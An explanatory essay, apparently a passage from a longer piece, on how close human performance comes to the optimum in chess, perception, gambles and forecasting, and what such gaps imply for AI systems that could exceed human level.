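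The phones show that human chess is far from compute-optimal, because they use a better method that needs less computation and less energy. This holds even at Carlsmith's low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup>, which is 20,000 times what the 2009 phone had. It also holds if most of the brain is busy with other things during a game. The phone's share of the brain's computation, one two-millionth, corresponds to about 43,000 of its 86 billion neurons, and a grandmaster surely uses more than that.

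But a brain couldn't run Pocket Fritz. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, and in that time the phone carried out half a million instructions one after another. Brains get their computing power from billions of slow parts working at once, but conscious planning doesn't seem able to use them in parallel. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters to think aloud, they typically mentioned a few dozen positions in about ten minutes, while Pocket Fritz could look at several million. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the phone shows that people fall short of the best program for any machine with the same computation, without showing that they fall short of the best program for a brain.

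### Chess without search

Some chess programs choose moves without looking ahead, which makes them a closer match for a brain. Leela's BT4 neural network suggests moves from the current position alone and plays at grandmaster level this way, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares with 1,024 numbers, which means choosing a move takes on the order of 10<sup>10</sup> operations. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain would do that many in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

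Networks like this can also recognise features that usually take long calculation to establish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break. The network found the only move that reached the fortress and evaluated the position as a draw.

The slowness of neurons explains less of the human shortfall here. Fifteen layers is a short chain of steps, and most of the work within each layer can happen in parallel, as it does in a brain. A brain has enough parts and enough time to do something similar. Human chess intuition may work this way, since a grandmaster sees good candidate moves almost immediately. If so, intuition uses the available computation much less effectively than the network does.

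Learning might explain the difference, because a network that plays cheaply may have been expensive to train. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a searchless network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, as they describe in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games on Lichess. The training ran through about 40 billion examples of roughly 80 tokens each. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

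6 × 270 million × 80 × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

A brain would perform that many operations in about 16 years at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, two months at 10<sup>15</sup>, and 14 hours at 10<sup>17</sup>. Grandmasters typically need at least ten years of serious practice. On Carlsmith's central figure, the network also learned chess with less computation than a person uses, while on his lowest figure the two are about equal. This comparison leaves out all the computation that went into developing Stockfish. Because the network saw vastly more positions than any person could, the comparison is much better evidence about computation than about sample efficiency.

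Searchless networks aren't the best use of computation in chess. Ruoss and colleagues say that their network is weaker than Stockfish 16, is too slow to be practical, and would do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. They also say that it plays at grandmaster level only against people.

None of this shows that people make poor use of their brains overall. The same brain that plays chess also has to recognise faces, follow conversations and cross roads, and its design reflects what was useful to ancestors who never played chess. A design that scores 100 at chess and zero at 99 other tasks would win every game of chess against one that scores 60 at all 100 tasks, but its average score would be 1 rather than 60. Showing that a general mind is far from compute-optimal would require a machine that matches it across a similar range of tasks with a similar amount of computation.

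### Exam questions and unfamiliar games

We can run a rough version of that test with general-purpose language models. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. AI companies don't publish the size of their best models, but their prices imply a limit on how much energy the models can use.

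Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna can score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for 0.04 cents a question. Specialists have scored slightly lower in their own fields. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys four watt-hours of electricity. An expert's brain uses ten watt-hours in half an hour of thinking about a question. Unless OpenAI sells answers for less than the electricity costs, the model uses less energy than that expert. An expert who needed only 12 minutes might match the model's energy use.

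People do much better for their budget in unfamiliar surroundings. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person to complete nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3's unexplained video games, but its best run cost about $340 a game. If a person takes 20 minutes over a game, their time costs $10 at $30 an hour. Their brain uses about seven watt-hours, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The model must have used vastly more energy, because if it had used only seven watt-hours, electricity would account for just two millionths of its price, which is not credible.

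This advantage may not last long. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score on game-based puzzles has been falling by a factor of 7 to 10 a year. At that rate, the cost of a game would fall from $340 to $10 in about 18 to 22 months.

The difficulty of physical tasks often has little to do with the amount of computation. The network that steered the winning drone in Abu Dhabi in 2025 needed only about ten million operations a second, not counting the vision system. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> very low-precision operations a second on 130 watts, so a robot can carry about as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

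Robots still make mistakes that a person using the same amount of computation would not. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave robot-control models instructions that conflicted with the task a scene had always been paired with in training. One model carried out 97% of instructions in a scene where only the instruction could identify the task, but it never followed a changed instruction where the layout had always identified the task. A second model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, followed the changed instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. A person told to pick up the cup instead of the plate would have no trouble doing so. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the two models to how their developers trained them, so better training might fix the problem without more computation.

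These results prove less than the phone's victory at chess, because an undiscovered method may be better than the brain's. People could be close to the best possible at coping with new surroundings, or as far from it as they are at chess.

### The falling cost of the same score

The recent fall in the cost of AI suggests how much can be saved through better methods. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 1/725 of that cost.

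Some of this fall comes from cheaper chips and from competition squeezing profits, rather than from better use of computation. One reader of the article objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, which would also make prices fall faster than costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found a smaller overall fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about three to better algorithms after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

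Even a factor of three per year compounds to 27 over three years, so a system from three years ago used at least 27 times as much computation per answer as the task required. Part of the saving comes from training small models for longer, which moves some of the computation from running the model to training it. But training has become more efficient too. Epoch AI, which published Roodman's figures, estimates that the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year, or about 200 over three years.

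Early systems therefore used far more computation than they needed. Each system that does the same work with less computation shows that its predecessors wasted some, just as the phone shows that human chess players do. But the trend can't show how much waste remains, because the computation required would fall in much the same way whether the minimum is a tenth of today's level or a millionth.

When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of that score falls by 66% a quarter, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter. If the rate kept shrinking in the same proportion, the cost would level off at about 1/24 of its two-year value. That level may not be the true limit, however. Roodman and Bye suggest that the decline slows because companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. This would happen even if much cheaper methods remained undiscovered.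 Counting the operations behind each answer, instead of its price, would remove this problem, but AI companies rarely publish those numbers.

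## Why people come close to the optimum in some tasks and not in others

People come closest to the best possible performance when they combine sight with touch or aim at a simple target. They fall much further short at chess, Go and predicting text. The table lists these cases in different units, so it is a better guide to where gaps exist than to which gap is largest.

| Task | Standard and unit | People | Best machine | What is known of the ceiling |
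|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging height by sight and touch | Ideal observer with the same sensory errors; precision | Close to the ideal | – | Calculated exactly |
| Pointing near a penalty circle | Best aim for the same scatter; winnings | Most close to the maximum | – | Calculated exactly for a given scatter |
| Finding a known pattern in visual noise | Ideal observer; share of information used | Above 50% | 100% | Calculated exactly |
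| Matching strangers' faces | Score from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 | Students 0.68, forensic examiners 0.93 | 0.96 in 2017 | Close to 1 |
| Mammography problem, in probabilities | Bayes' rule; share of people close to the answer | 8% of physicians | 100% | Calculated exactly |
| Forecasting world events | Alexander's rough scale | Average 0, professionals 35, best team 40–50 | About level with professionals | Unknown; Alexander's estimates run from 56 to 85 |
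| Chess | Head start needed for an even score | Top grandmasters about a rook in blitz, less in slow games | Leela's odds bots | Unknown |
| Go | Head start in stones | World's top player about two | KataGo | Unknown; players used to guess three stones |
| Guessing the next token of web text | Share right | 29% | 49% in 2020, higher since | Unknown |
| Learning unexplained video games | Actions needed | Median person sets the standard | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Unknown |
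| Proving theorems | Open problems solved | Riemann hypothesis open for 167 years | Found a proof with one mathematician | Unknown for any realistic amount of computation |

People match the ideal only in the tasks in the top two rows. For both, the researchers defined the ideal as the best possible performance given the person's own sensory errors or unsteady hand, so part of the difference between these tasks and the others may come from the standards used.

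### Allowing for human error

In the pointing game, the invented player who overestimated their own scatter still won 90% of the most anyone with their actual scatter could win. A machine with a perfectly steady finger would earn 100 points a touch, so the player's 56.3 points are only 56% of the machine's score. A researcher who checked only whether the player had found the best aim point would record an error.

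Bowers and Davis point out in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that, under the most lenient of these standards, a person counts as near-optimal no matter how badly their eyes and nerves are designed, as long as their brain makes good decisions with the poor signals it gets.

Researchers who study written gambles usually make no such allowance and test only for consistency. Jarvstad (2012), in *The optimality of perception and cognition*, describes a well-known example from Kahneman and Tversky. People choose between an 80% chance of £4,000 and a certain £3,000, and then between a 20% chance of £4,000 and a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility and chooses the £3,000 option in one pair should choose it in the other. Most people take the certain £3,000 but then prefer the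 20% chance of £4,000.

| Choices | Average winnings from both gambles | Share of the maximum | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 both times | £3,200 + £800 = £4,000 | 100% | Yes |
| Certain £3,000, then a chance of £4,000 | £3,000 + £800 = £3,800 | 95% | No |
| £3,000 both times | £3,000 + £750 = £3,750 | 94% | Yes |

Most people therefore fail the test of rationality but still achieve 95% of the maximum, and on average they win more than a cautious person who passes the test.

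Even among pointing tasks, small changes can affect whether people appear optimal. Jarvstad and colleagues had 16 people choose between a small disc worth 100 points and a larger one that was easier to hit, with a 25-point penalty for missing. For eight of them, the larger disc was worth 50 points, and six of the eight were statistically indistinguishable from optimal. For the other eight, it was worth 75 points and the sizes and distances were slightly different, and only one was indistinguishable from optimal. Yet the two groups earned similar shares of the maximum. Luck played a larger part in the 50-point version, which made a similar shortfall harder to detect.

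An invented example from the same paper shows how large this effect can be. An ideal agent shoots at two targets 40 times each. If hits are worth 259 and 10 points, its expected average is 134 points a round, but luck makes the average vary over a range about 80 points wide. If hits are worth 115 and 100 points, the expected average is still 134, but the range is only about 45 points wide. Someone who averaged 100 points would pass as optimal with the first set of rewards but not with the second.

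Giving the ideal agent the same scatter in its aim as the person can also hide errors the person could have avoided. Jarvstad and colleagues found that people aimed less precisely at large targets than at small ones. When the researchers asked five people to be equally precise with both, at least three managed it. An ideal agent with the less precise aim therefore builds in scatter that some people could avoid, as if it were a physical limit of the hand. Correcting for this lowered people's scores by about two percentage points.

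The choice of standard can't explain every gap. In the dice game, students gave up about a third of their expected winnings, which is a large loss by any standard. The people Drevet and colleagues tested scored about ten percentage points below the best score possible given their errors in seeing.

### Giving people the same gamble in different forms

To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the standard used to judge it, researchers can give the same people the same decision in different forms. In *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) did this by turning gambles into pointing tasks. They trained people to hit targets quickly, then replaced written probabilities with targets. For example, a target that someone hits half the time stands for a 50% chance.

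People took more risks when a gamble depended on their own pointing than when it was written out. According to Jarvstad, they were inconsistent about equally often with both kinds of gamble, so pointing did not make them more rational in that sense. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used 120 pairs of gambles to estimate how much weight each person gave to different probabilities. With written gambles, people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For example, someone who treats a 20% chance of $100 as if it were 30% would pay up to $30 for it, although it is worth $20 on average. With pointing, people gave small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much. The probabilities ran from 20% to 96%, so the experiment did not test rare events.

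Jarvstad's thesis adds a third form, mental arithmetic, in an experiment that became a joint paper in 2013. Eighteen people practised two tasks, 300 times each. In one, they pointed at a bar under time pressure. In the other, they quickly added four numbers and scored a hit if their answer was close enough to the true sum. Jarvstad calculated how wide a bar or margin of error each person needed for any given chance of a hit. Each person chose between 120 pairs of gambles in all three forms, without feedback, knowing that one chosen gamble would count for real money.

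In all three forms of the task, people chose the better gamble about 75% of the time and earned about 92% of the maximum. They lost little by their mistakes because they made most of them when the two gambles were nearly equal in value. Statistical tests favoured equal performance across the three forms over a difference, by factors of 3.6 to 5.6. A blog summary with the same title as the paper, *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good* (2015), highlights that a person's choices in one form predicted their choices in a second form better than other people's choices in that second form did.

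The figure of 92% overstates how well people chose, because someone who chose at random would earn the average of the two gambles in each pair, which is always at least half the value of the better one. People therefore covered at most 84% of the distance between random and perfect choice.

Like Wu and colleagues, Jarvstad found that people seemed to underweight small probabilities when pointing and overweight them in written gambles. But Jarvstad also asked people how often they expected to hit targets of various sizes, and most underestimated their accuracy. Suppose someone hits a narrow bar 10% of the time, believes the figure is 5%, and acts as if it were 8%. A researcher who knows only the true figure would conclude that this person underweights small probabilities, when in fact they overweight their own estimate of 5%. When Jarvstad used people's own estimates, most people overweighted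 small probabilities in all three forms.

These experiments are good evidence that people choose between simple gambles about equally well whether the probabilities depend on their own pointing, depend on their own arithmetic or are written down. They are weaker evidence about problems like Linda's or the mammogram, in which people have to work out the probability before they can use it. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* also points out that a pointing gamble differs from a written one both in where the uncertainty comes from and in how people see it, as a bar instead of a number, so either could cause a difference in behaviour.

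Decisions about timing show a similar pattern. In another of Jarvstad's experiments, five people decided how long to spend on each item during two-minute periods in which they earned points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones. They timed their answers about equally well whether they were judging moving dots, doing arithmetic or rotating shapes in their heads. In a related experiment, people slowed down too much when the penalty for a wrong answer was much larger than the reward for a right one, but they were still about 97% efficient.

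### Learning from experience or from a description

People may choose well in pointing games because they learn the probabilities from experience. In a type of experiment that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues used in 2004, people try two buttons as often as they like and then choose one to play for money. One button might pay £3 every time and the other £32 on 10% of presses. Jarvstad reports that about 80% of people choose the certain £3 after trying the buttons, compared with about 50% of those who read a description of the buttons.

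In this case, people who learn from experience end up further from the optimum than people who read a description. The risky button is worth £3.20 a press on average, so choosing the certain £3 gives up about 6% of that. The group that learns from experience loses 5% on average, and the group that reads a description loses about 3%.

But the people who tried the buttons may have made good use of what they saw. Someone who presses the risky button ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the £32. A person who never saw it, and had no other information, would be right to take the £3. Part of the extra loss may therefore come from too little information.

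People who try the buttons can also track each button's average payout without weighing a probability against a prize. Jarvstad therefore thinks such experiments may test a simpler kind of learning than written gambles do.

### Practice and feedback

Practice can teach people how much their touches scatter or how often a hidden cursor shifts, but it doesn't always correct a poor strategy. In Keiji Ota's timing task, people were still biased after nine days of practice. Doctors see test results throughout their careers, yet Bowers and Davis cite a 2002 study by Johann Steurer and colleagues in which only 22% of general practitioners correctly estimated the chance of disease after a positive test. Those doctors were attending courses on evidence-based medicine, so the figure for doctors in general may be lower.

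One reason is that results vary by luck, which hides the difference between a good strategy and a slightly worse one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level, a person would need roughly

attempts with each strategy = 2.8² × (sum of the two strategies' variances) ÷ (difference in average result)²

The observer who adjusted only half enough for uneven odds was right 76.0% of the time instead of 77.7%. By the formula, noticing that difference would take about 9,700 attempts with each strategy. In the pointing game with a 500-point penalty, aiming at the middle of the green circle instead of the best point turns an average gain of 36 points into an average loss of 112. About 25 touches with each aim would be enough to notice that difference.

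Feedback should therefore remove errors that lower the score a lot and leave those that barely affect it, which would produce high scores with small, lasting biases. That fits much of the research on perception and pointing but doesn't explain all of it. Players in the pointing game moved their aim as soon as the penalty changed, before they could learn anything about the change from feedback. Jarvstad's participants also reached 92% without any feedback on their choices.

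### Evolution

Animals judged distances and controlled their limbs for hundreds of millions of years before people invented percentages. If natural selection improves whatever animals do most, people should come closer to the optimum in seeing and moving than in probability problems and chess. Students solve about three times as many Bayesian problems when given counts as when given probabilities, which fits this idea. People's skill with familiar faces fits it too, since our ancestors probably saw few strangers.

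But survival also depended on judgement. Jarvstad notes that if perception really were much closer to optimal than thought, our ancestors would have been much better at choosing where to step on a rocky ridge than at choosing which prey to hunt, and asks why that should be. Bowers and Davis note that natural selection favours whatever works better than the alternatives, and that this may still fall well short of the best possible.

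The evolutionary explanation is also hard to separate from practice, because everyone who can see has practised seeing since birth. Reading comes closer to a test, since it is recent but heavily practised. Adults remain inefficient at recognising faint words, so practice alone doesn't always make up for a short evolutionary history. But one case supports the explanation only weakly, and people's errors in ancient tasks such as visual search count against it.

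### The number of possibilities

An observer who combines sight with touch has to set only one weight. The simple pointing game is also easy to search, but people stopped finding the best aim when Shih-Wei Wu and colleagues made the layouts less regular. A chess player who can choose among 35 moves each turn faces about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and more than two trillion sequences of eight.

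Some everyday problems are far too large to solve exactly. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of smell. People can recognise at least 1,000 odours, and any combination of them might be present, so an ideal observer who checked every combination would have to consider 2<sup>1,000</sup> possibilities, a number with more than 300 digits. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that brains must use approximations in complex tasks, even where people's answers resemble the ideal ones.

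The number of possibilities probably explains much of the gap between people and the optimum in chess, Go and mathematics, where better judgement and more search both help. It explains less when there are few possibilities. In Yeon and Rahnev's experiments, people chose poorly between a few options that a simple program could easily have handled. Likewise, the mammography problem has only two possibilities and takes a few lines of arithmetic.

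People fall far short of the optimum in both the mammography problem and chess, but a short lesson can close the gap only in the mammography problem, where people lack the method. Someone who knows Bayes' rule and has a calculator can find the correct answer in a minute, but no known method lets a person or a computer play perfect chess.

### Choosing the assumptions afterwards

All of these explanations assume that people really do come close to the optimum in some tasks. Bowers and Davis argue that much of the evidence is weak, because researchers can adjust the prior, the assumed noise or the costs until the ideal observer's behaviour fits what people did. For example, suppose an object moves at 10 cm a second and a person judges its speed to be 8. A simple Bayesian model gives

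judged speed = *w* × (speed expected beforehand) + (1 − *w*) × (speed seen)

Suppose a person sees an object moving at a speed of 10 and judges its speed to be 8. This fits the theory that people take a weighted average of the speed they see and the speed they expected, if the person expected a speed of 6 and gave that expectation a weight of one half. It fits equally well if the person expected no movement and gave that a weight of one fifth. If the person had answered 12, an expected speed of 14 with a weight of one half would have fitted too. A single answer can't count against the theory unless the researcher measures the expected speed or its weight separately.

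Bowers and Davis find this problem in work on how people perceive speed. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues proposed that objects look slower at low contrast because people expect objects to move slowly. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this expectation, or prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Eero Simoncelli replied that a different prior that increases at high speeds could account for that result as well.

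Researchers have just as much freedom in deciding what people are trying to optimise. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump before the kick. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that goalkeepers are optimising something besides saves, because letting in a goal feels worse if they never moved. That may be true, but Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

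Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raise two related problems in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* One is task selection, which makes people look better if researchers concentrate on tasks where the ideal fits their behavior. The other is model selection, in which researchers choose a different version of the ideal for each task. Rahnev and Denison suspect that studies of how people combine their senses underreport failures, which is a version of the first problem.

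Griffiths and colleagues reply that Bayesian researchers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. These researchers use the best solution to a problem to explain why people behave as they do and, like Rahnev and Denison, call behaviour optimal only relative to stated assumptions. A particular model can fail a test, though the general approach can't. The same is true of other broad frameworks, such as the theory of evolution, which scientists judge by whether it keeps producing successful models. Griffiths and colleagues also say that rival theories of the mind are just as flexible, and that Bayesian models merely make their assumptions easier to see. They reject the charge that nobody compares these models with alternatives, citing a study that tested Bayesian models against seven others.

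In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) say that researchers do in practice treat a successful Bayesian model as evidence that people are near-optimal.

Griffiths and colleagues agree with their critics that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints on its assumptions, which is the point that matters most for measuring headroom. They offer the study of everyday quantities as an example, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from real records. Even there, the calculation matched people's predictions for pharaohs' reigns only after the researchers replaced the records with students' mistaken beliefs. They measured those beliefs separately rather than inventing a prior that fitted, but accurate reasoning from a mistaken belief still gives a poor prediction.

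By the same test, the ridge experiment is stronger evidence than the hidden-cursor experiment, because only Ernst and Banks measured people's uncertainty separately.

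## What the gaps imply for AI systems beyond human level

A machine can outperform people by drawing better conclusions from the same information, or by having more resources, such as speed, memory, data or copies of itself. Where people already draw the best conclusions the information allows, a machine may still reach them much faster. People who disagree about how far AI can go beyond human level often have different advantages in mind.

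### Chollet's upper bound

In posts from March 2026, Chollet argued that intelligence has a maximum and that further gains near it are small. The economist Noah Smith quotes two of the posts on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and writes that people wrongly picture it as something like height, which can keep increasing. As in his 2019 definition, the ratio is between the skill someone gains and the experience they use to gain it. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly round.

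He thinks smart people are slightly below the maximum. Machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but in his view people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

Nobody can learn more from an experience than it contains, so learning has a maximum. People come close to it when they combine sight with touch, but not when they add up evidence from a sequence of cards or learn to sort eight figures into two groups. Chollet defines intelligence by the skill someone reaches with a given amount of experience, and forgetting an example lowers that skill as much as misunderstanding it does, although he might blame the slow learning in the sorting task on memory, which he counts separately from intelligence.

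Even if people learned as much as possible from each experience, machines could still become much more skilled by getting more experience. AlphaZero played about 240 times as many games of chess as a person could play in 50 years. If it learned a hundredth as much from each game as a person does, it would still have learned more than twice as much in total.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell disputes the claim about external tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once. Comparing every pair of variables at one pair a minute, eight hours a day, would take about a working year, and comparing every set of three at the same rate would take more than 170. Towell's main example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at the same time. Biologists with supercomputers worked on it for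 decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes accurately.

Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built, but by that standard no AI system could ever surpass people. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing machines with experts limited to 2010 technology. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined in laboratories, so it is better evidence for the value of memory and data than for a higher conversion ratio.

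Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method is best at every possible problem. This is a weak argument against Chollet because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern.

Chollet had made a broader case against runaway progress in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One of Chollet's arguments was that no person has ever designed anything smarter than themselves. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls this argument circular and points out that a team can build a system that surpasses each of its members in many fields.

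### Speed, memory, copies and data

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. The last is very hard for people to match because they speak at about 39 bits a second. At that rate, passing on one gigabyte would take six and a half years of nonstop talking. Identical AI systems, by contrast, can send each other the changes that learning makes to their networks.

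The table separates better inference from the other advantages and gives cases in which each one matters.

| Advantage | Cases in which it matters | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Better inference | Adding up evidence from cards; the mammography problem | The information available |
| Speed | Drone racing; table tennis; searching ahead in chess | Physical events take time, and searches grow exponentially |
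| Memory | Connecting distant fields of mathematics | Knowing which facts are relevant |
| Copies | The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes | Copies tend to make the same mistakes |
| Data and sensors | Retinal photographs; predicting text; reading the spin of a ball | Some data is slow or impossible to collect |

Most cases involve more than one advantage. For example, a chess network that plays without looking ahead uses little computation per move but has learned from billions of positions.

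Copies are most useful when they can divide up the work. They help less when they all answer the same question, because their errors are related. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average of *n* answers = variance of one answer × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*]

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten copies cuts the error variance to 55% of a single copy's, and averaging a million cuts it only to 50%. Averaging ten people with unrelated errors would cut it to 10%. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together.

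They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make computation three times as productive. Together these multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall by a factor of at least four a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. If these trends continue, AI companies could run millions of fast copies of a system that is no better than one person. This argument doesn't depend on better inference, so Chollet's upper bound doesn't count against it.

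Noah Smith makes a similar case in Noahpinion. He thinks people may already be near the maximum at some kinds of thinking, such as choosing a restaurant, but he expects machines to find patterns too complex for anyone to grasp or explain. He calls these patterns "cloud laws" and suggests that human language follows them. Groups of people can't easily find them because members have to simplify what they know to share it. The signs of a patient's sex in retinal photographs may be an example of such a pattern.

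These advantages help with some tasks much more than others, so AI's abilities are likely to stay uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing people and machines on a single scale for this reason. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better than most people at learning video games without instructions but got most of HumanSightBench's simple counting questions wrong.

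### Physical and theoretical limits

Genewein and colleagues also describe six limits that no intelligence can escape. One is fundamental physics, which restricts how fast signals travel and how much computation a given amount of energy allows. Today's computers are nowhere near the energy limit. By Landauer's principle, a data centre using one gigawatt could erase about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits a second. Nvidia H100 chips using all of that power would perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chips would reach less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

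Two other limits come from having to act in the physical world. An experiment that nobody can simulate accurately takes as long as the real process, and building things takes time and energy. The robot Ace, for example, reacts fast but doesn't match the professionals' heaviest spin.

Ignorance is the limit most likely to hold machines to the human level, because no one can measure the world perfectly and some outcomes depend on unmeasured details. At the foggy bus stop, for example, a superintelligent passenger with human eyes would name the right bus no more than 75% of the time. The last two limits, computational complexity and logic, constrain brains as much as machines. Genewein and colleagues add that none of the six limits makes it easy to tell whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

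Genewein and colleagues also list several practical obstacles, one of which is that research gets harder as a field matures. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI systems could do the research, growth in effective computation would multiply the number of AI researchers by 18 in little more than a year.

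Another possible obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper. AI systems learn mainly from human ideas, so they may be able to recombine those ideas but not form new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, however much text it had. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle the matter, because the agents that found it built on a method people had already developed. But very few human mathematicians introduce a new basic concept, so a system with this limit could still outperform almost all of them.

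To improve a system, developers also need to score its answers, which becomes difficult once the system knows more than the people scoring them. Chess and formal proofs avoid this problem because anyone can see who won a game and a computer can check each step of a proof. That may be one reason machines lead by so much in both.

### What human experts suggest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", think ignorance is often the main limit on performance. They argue that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far surpass people, because many tasks have high irreducible error and people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. So far, the best bots have caught up with professional forecasters but have no clear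 lead, which is consistent with the prediction.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is more optimistic about prediction, based on research into human experts. Experts rely largely on recognition. An experienced firefighter sees that a fire is a typical garage fire and knows what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, experts imagine how it might develop. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, these mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. Sotala argues that a machine with a larger working memory could consider many more causes and explore several possibilities at once.

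Sotala's main evidence is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. They had no special access to information, so many of the other participants' errors must have been avoidable. This is good evidence that most people are well below the best possible performance, but not that larger simulations are the way to reach it. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters did better mainly because their forecasts were less noisy. Simulating more causes also requires more assumptions, any of which could be wrong, and very simple formulas often predict as well as experts or better.

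People develop expertise only when they get quick, clear feedback in a field with stable patterns. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. Machines need feedback too, so they may also learn slowly in fields where results are rare or unclear. But better methods can make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

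### When small advantages add up

A small lead can matter a great deal if there are many contests. Suppose that a contest between two people is even, but a machine would win it 54% of the time. If the machine's results are independent, its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests *n*, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of *n*:

standard deviation of the number of wins = √(*n* × 0.54 × 0.46)

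| Contests | Expected wins | Standard deviation | Chance of winning more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 100 | 54 | 5 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 16 | 99.4% |

Gains can also compound. If the contests were bets at even odds and the machine staked 8% of its money each time, it would typically have about 25 times its starting money after 1,000 bets.

A small average advantage does not make an AI system almost certain to win a long series if the results have a common cause. Suppose that half of all opponents have a strategy that works against the system, which wins 46% of its contests against them and 62% against everyone else. It wins 54% on average. But in a series of 1,000 contests against one opponent, it will almost certainly lose if the opponent has the strategy and win otherwise. Its chance of winning the series against a randomly chosen opponent is therefore about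 50%, and adding more contests would not raise it.

Opponents can also learn during a series, as Jeffery Xiong seems to have done against Leela. They may even learn a trick that works almost every time, as Kellin Pelrine did against a top Go program. In financial markets, successful forecasters' trades move prices and reduce their lead. And the contests may not be equally important, since a company that wins most of its lawsuits can still go bankrupt from losing one.

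### Persuasion

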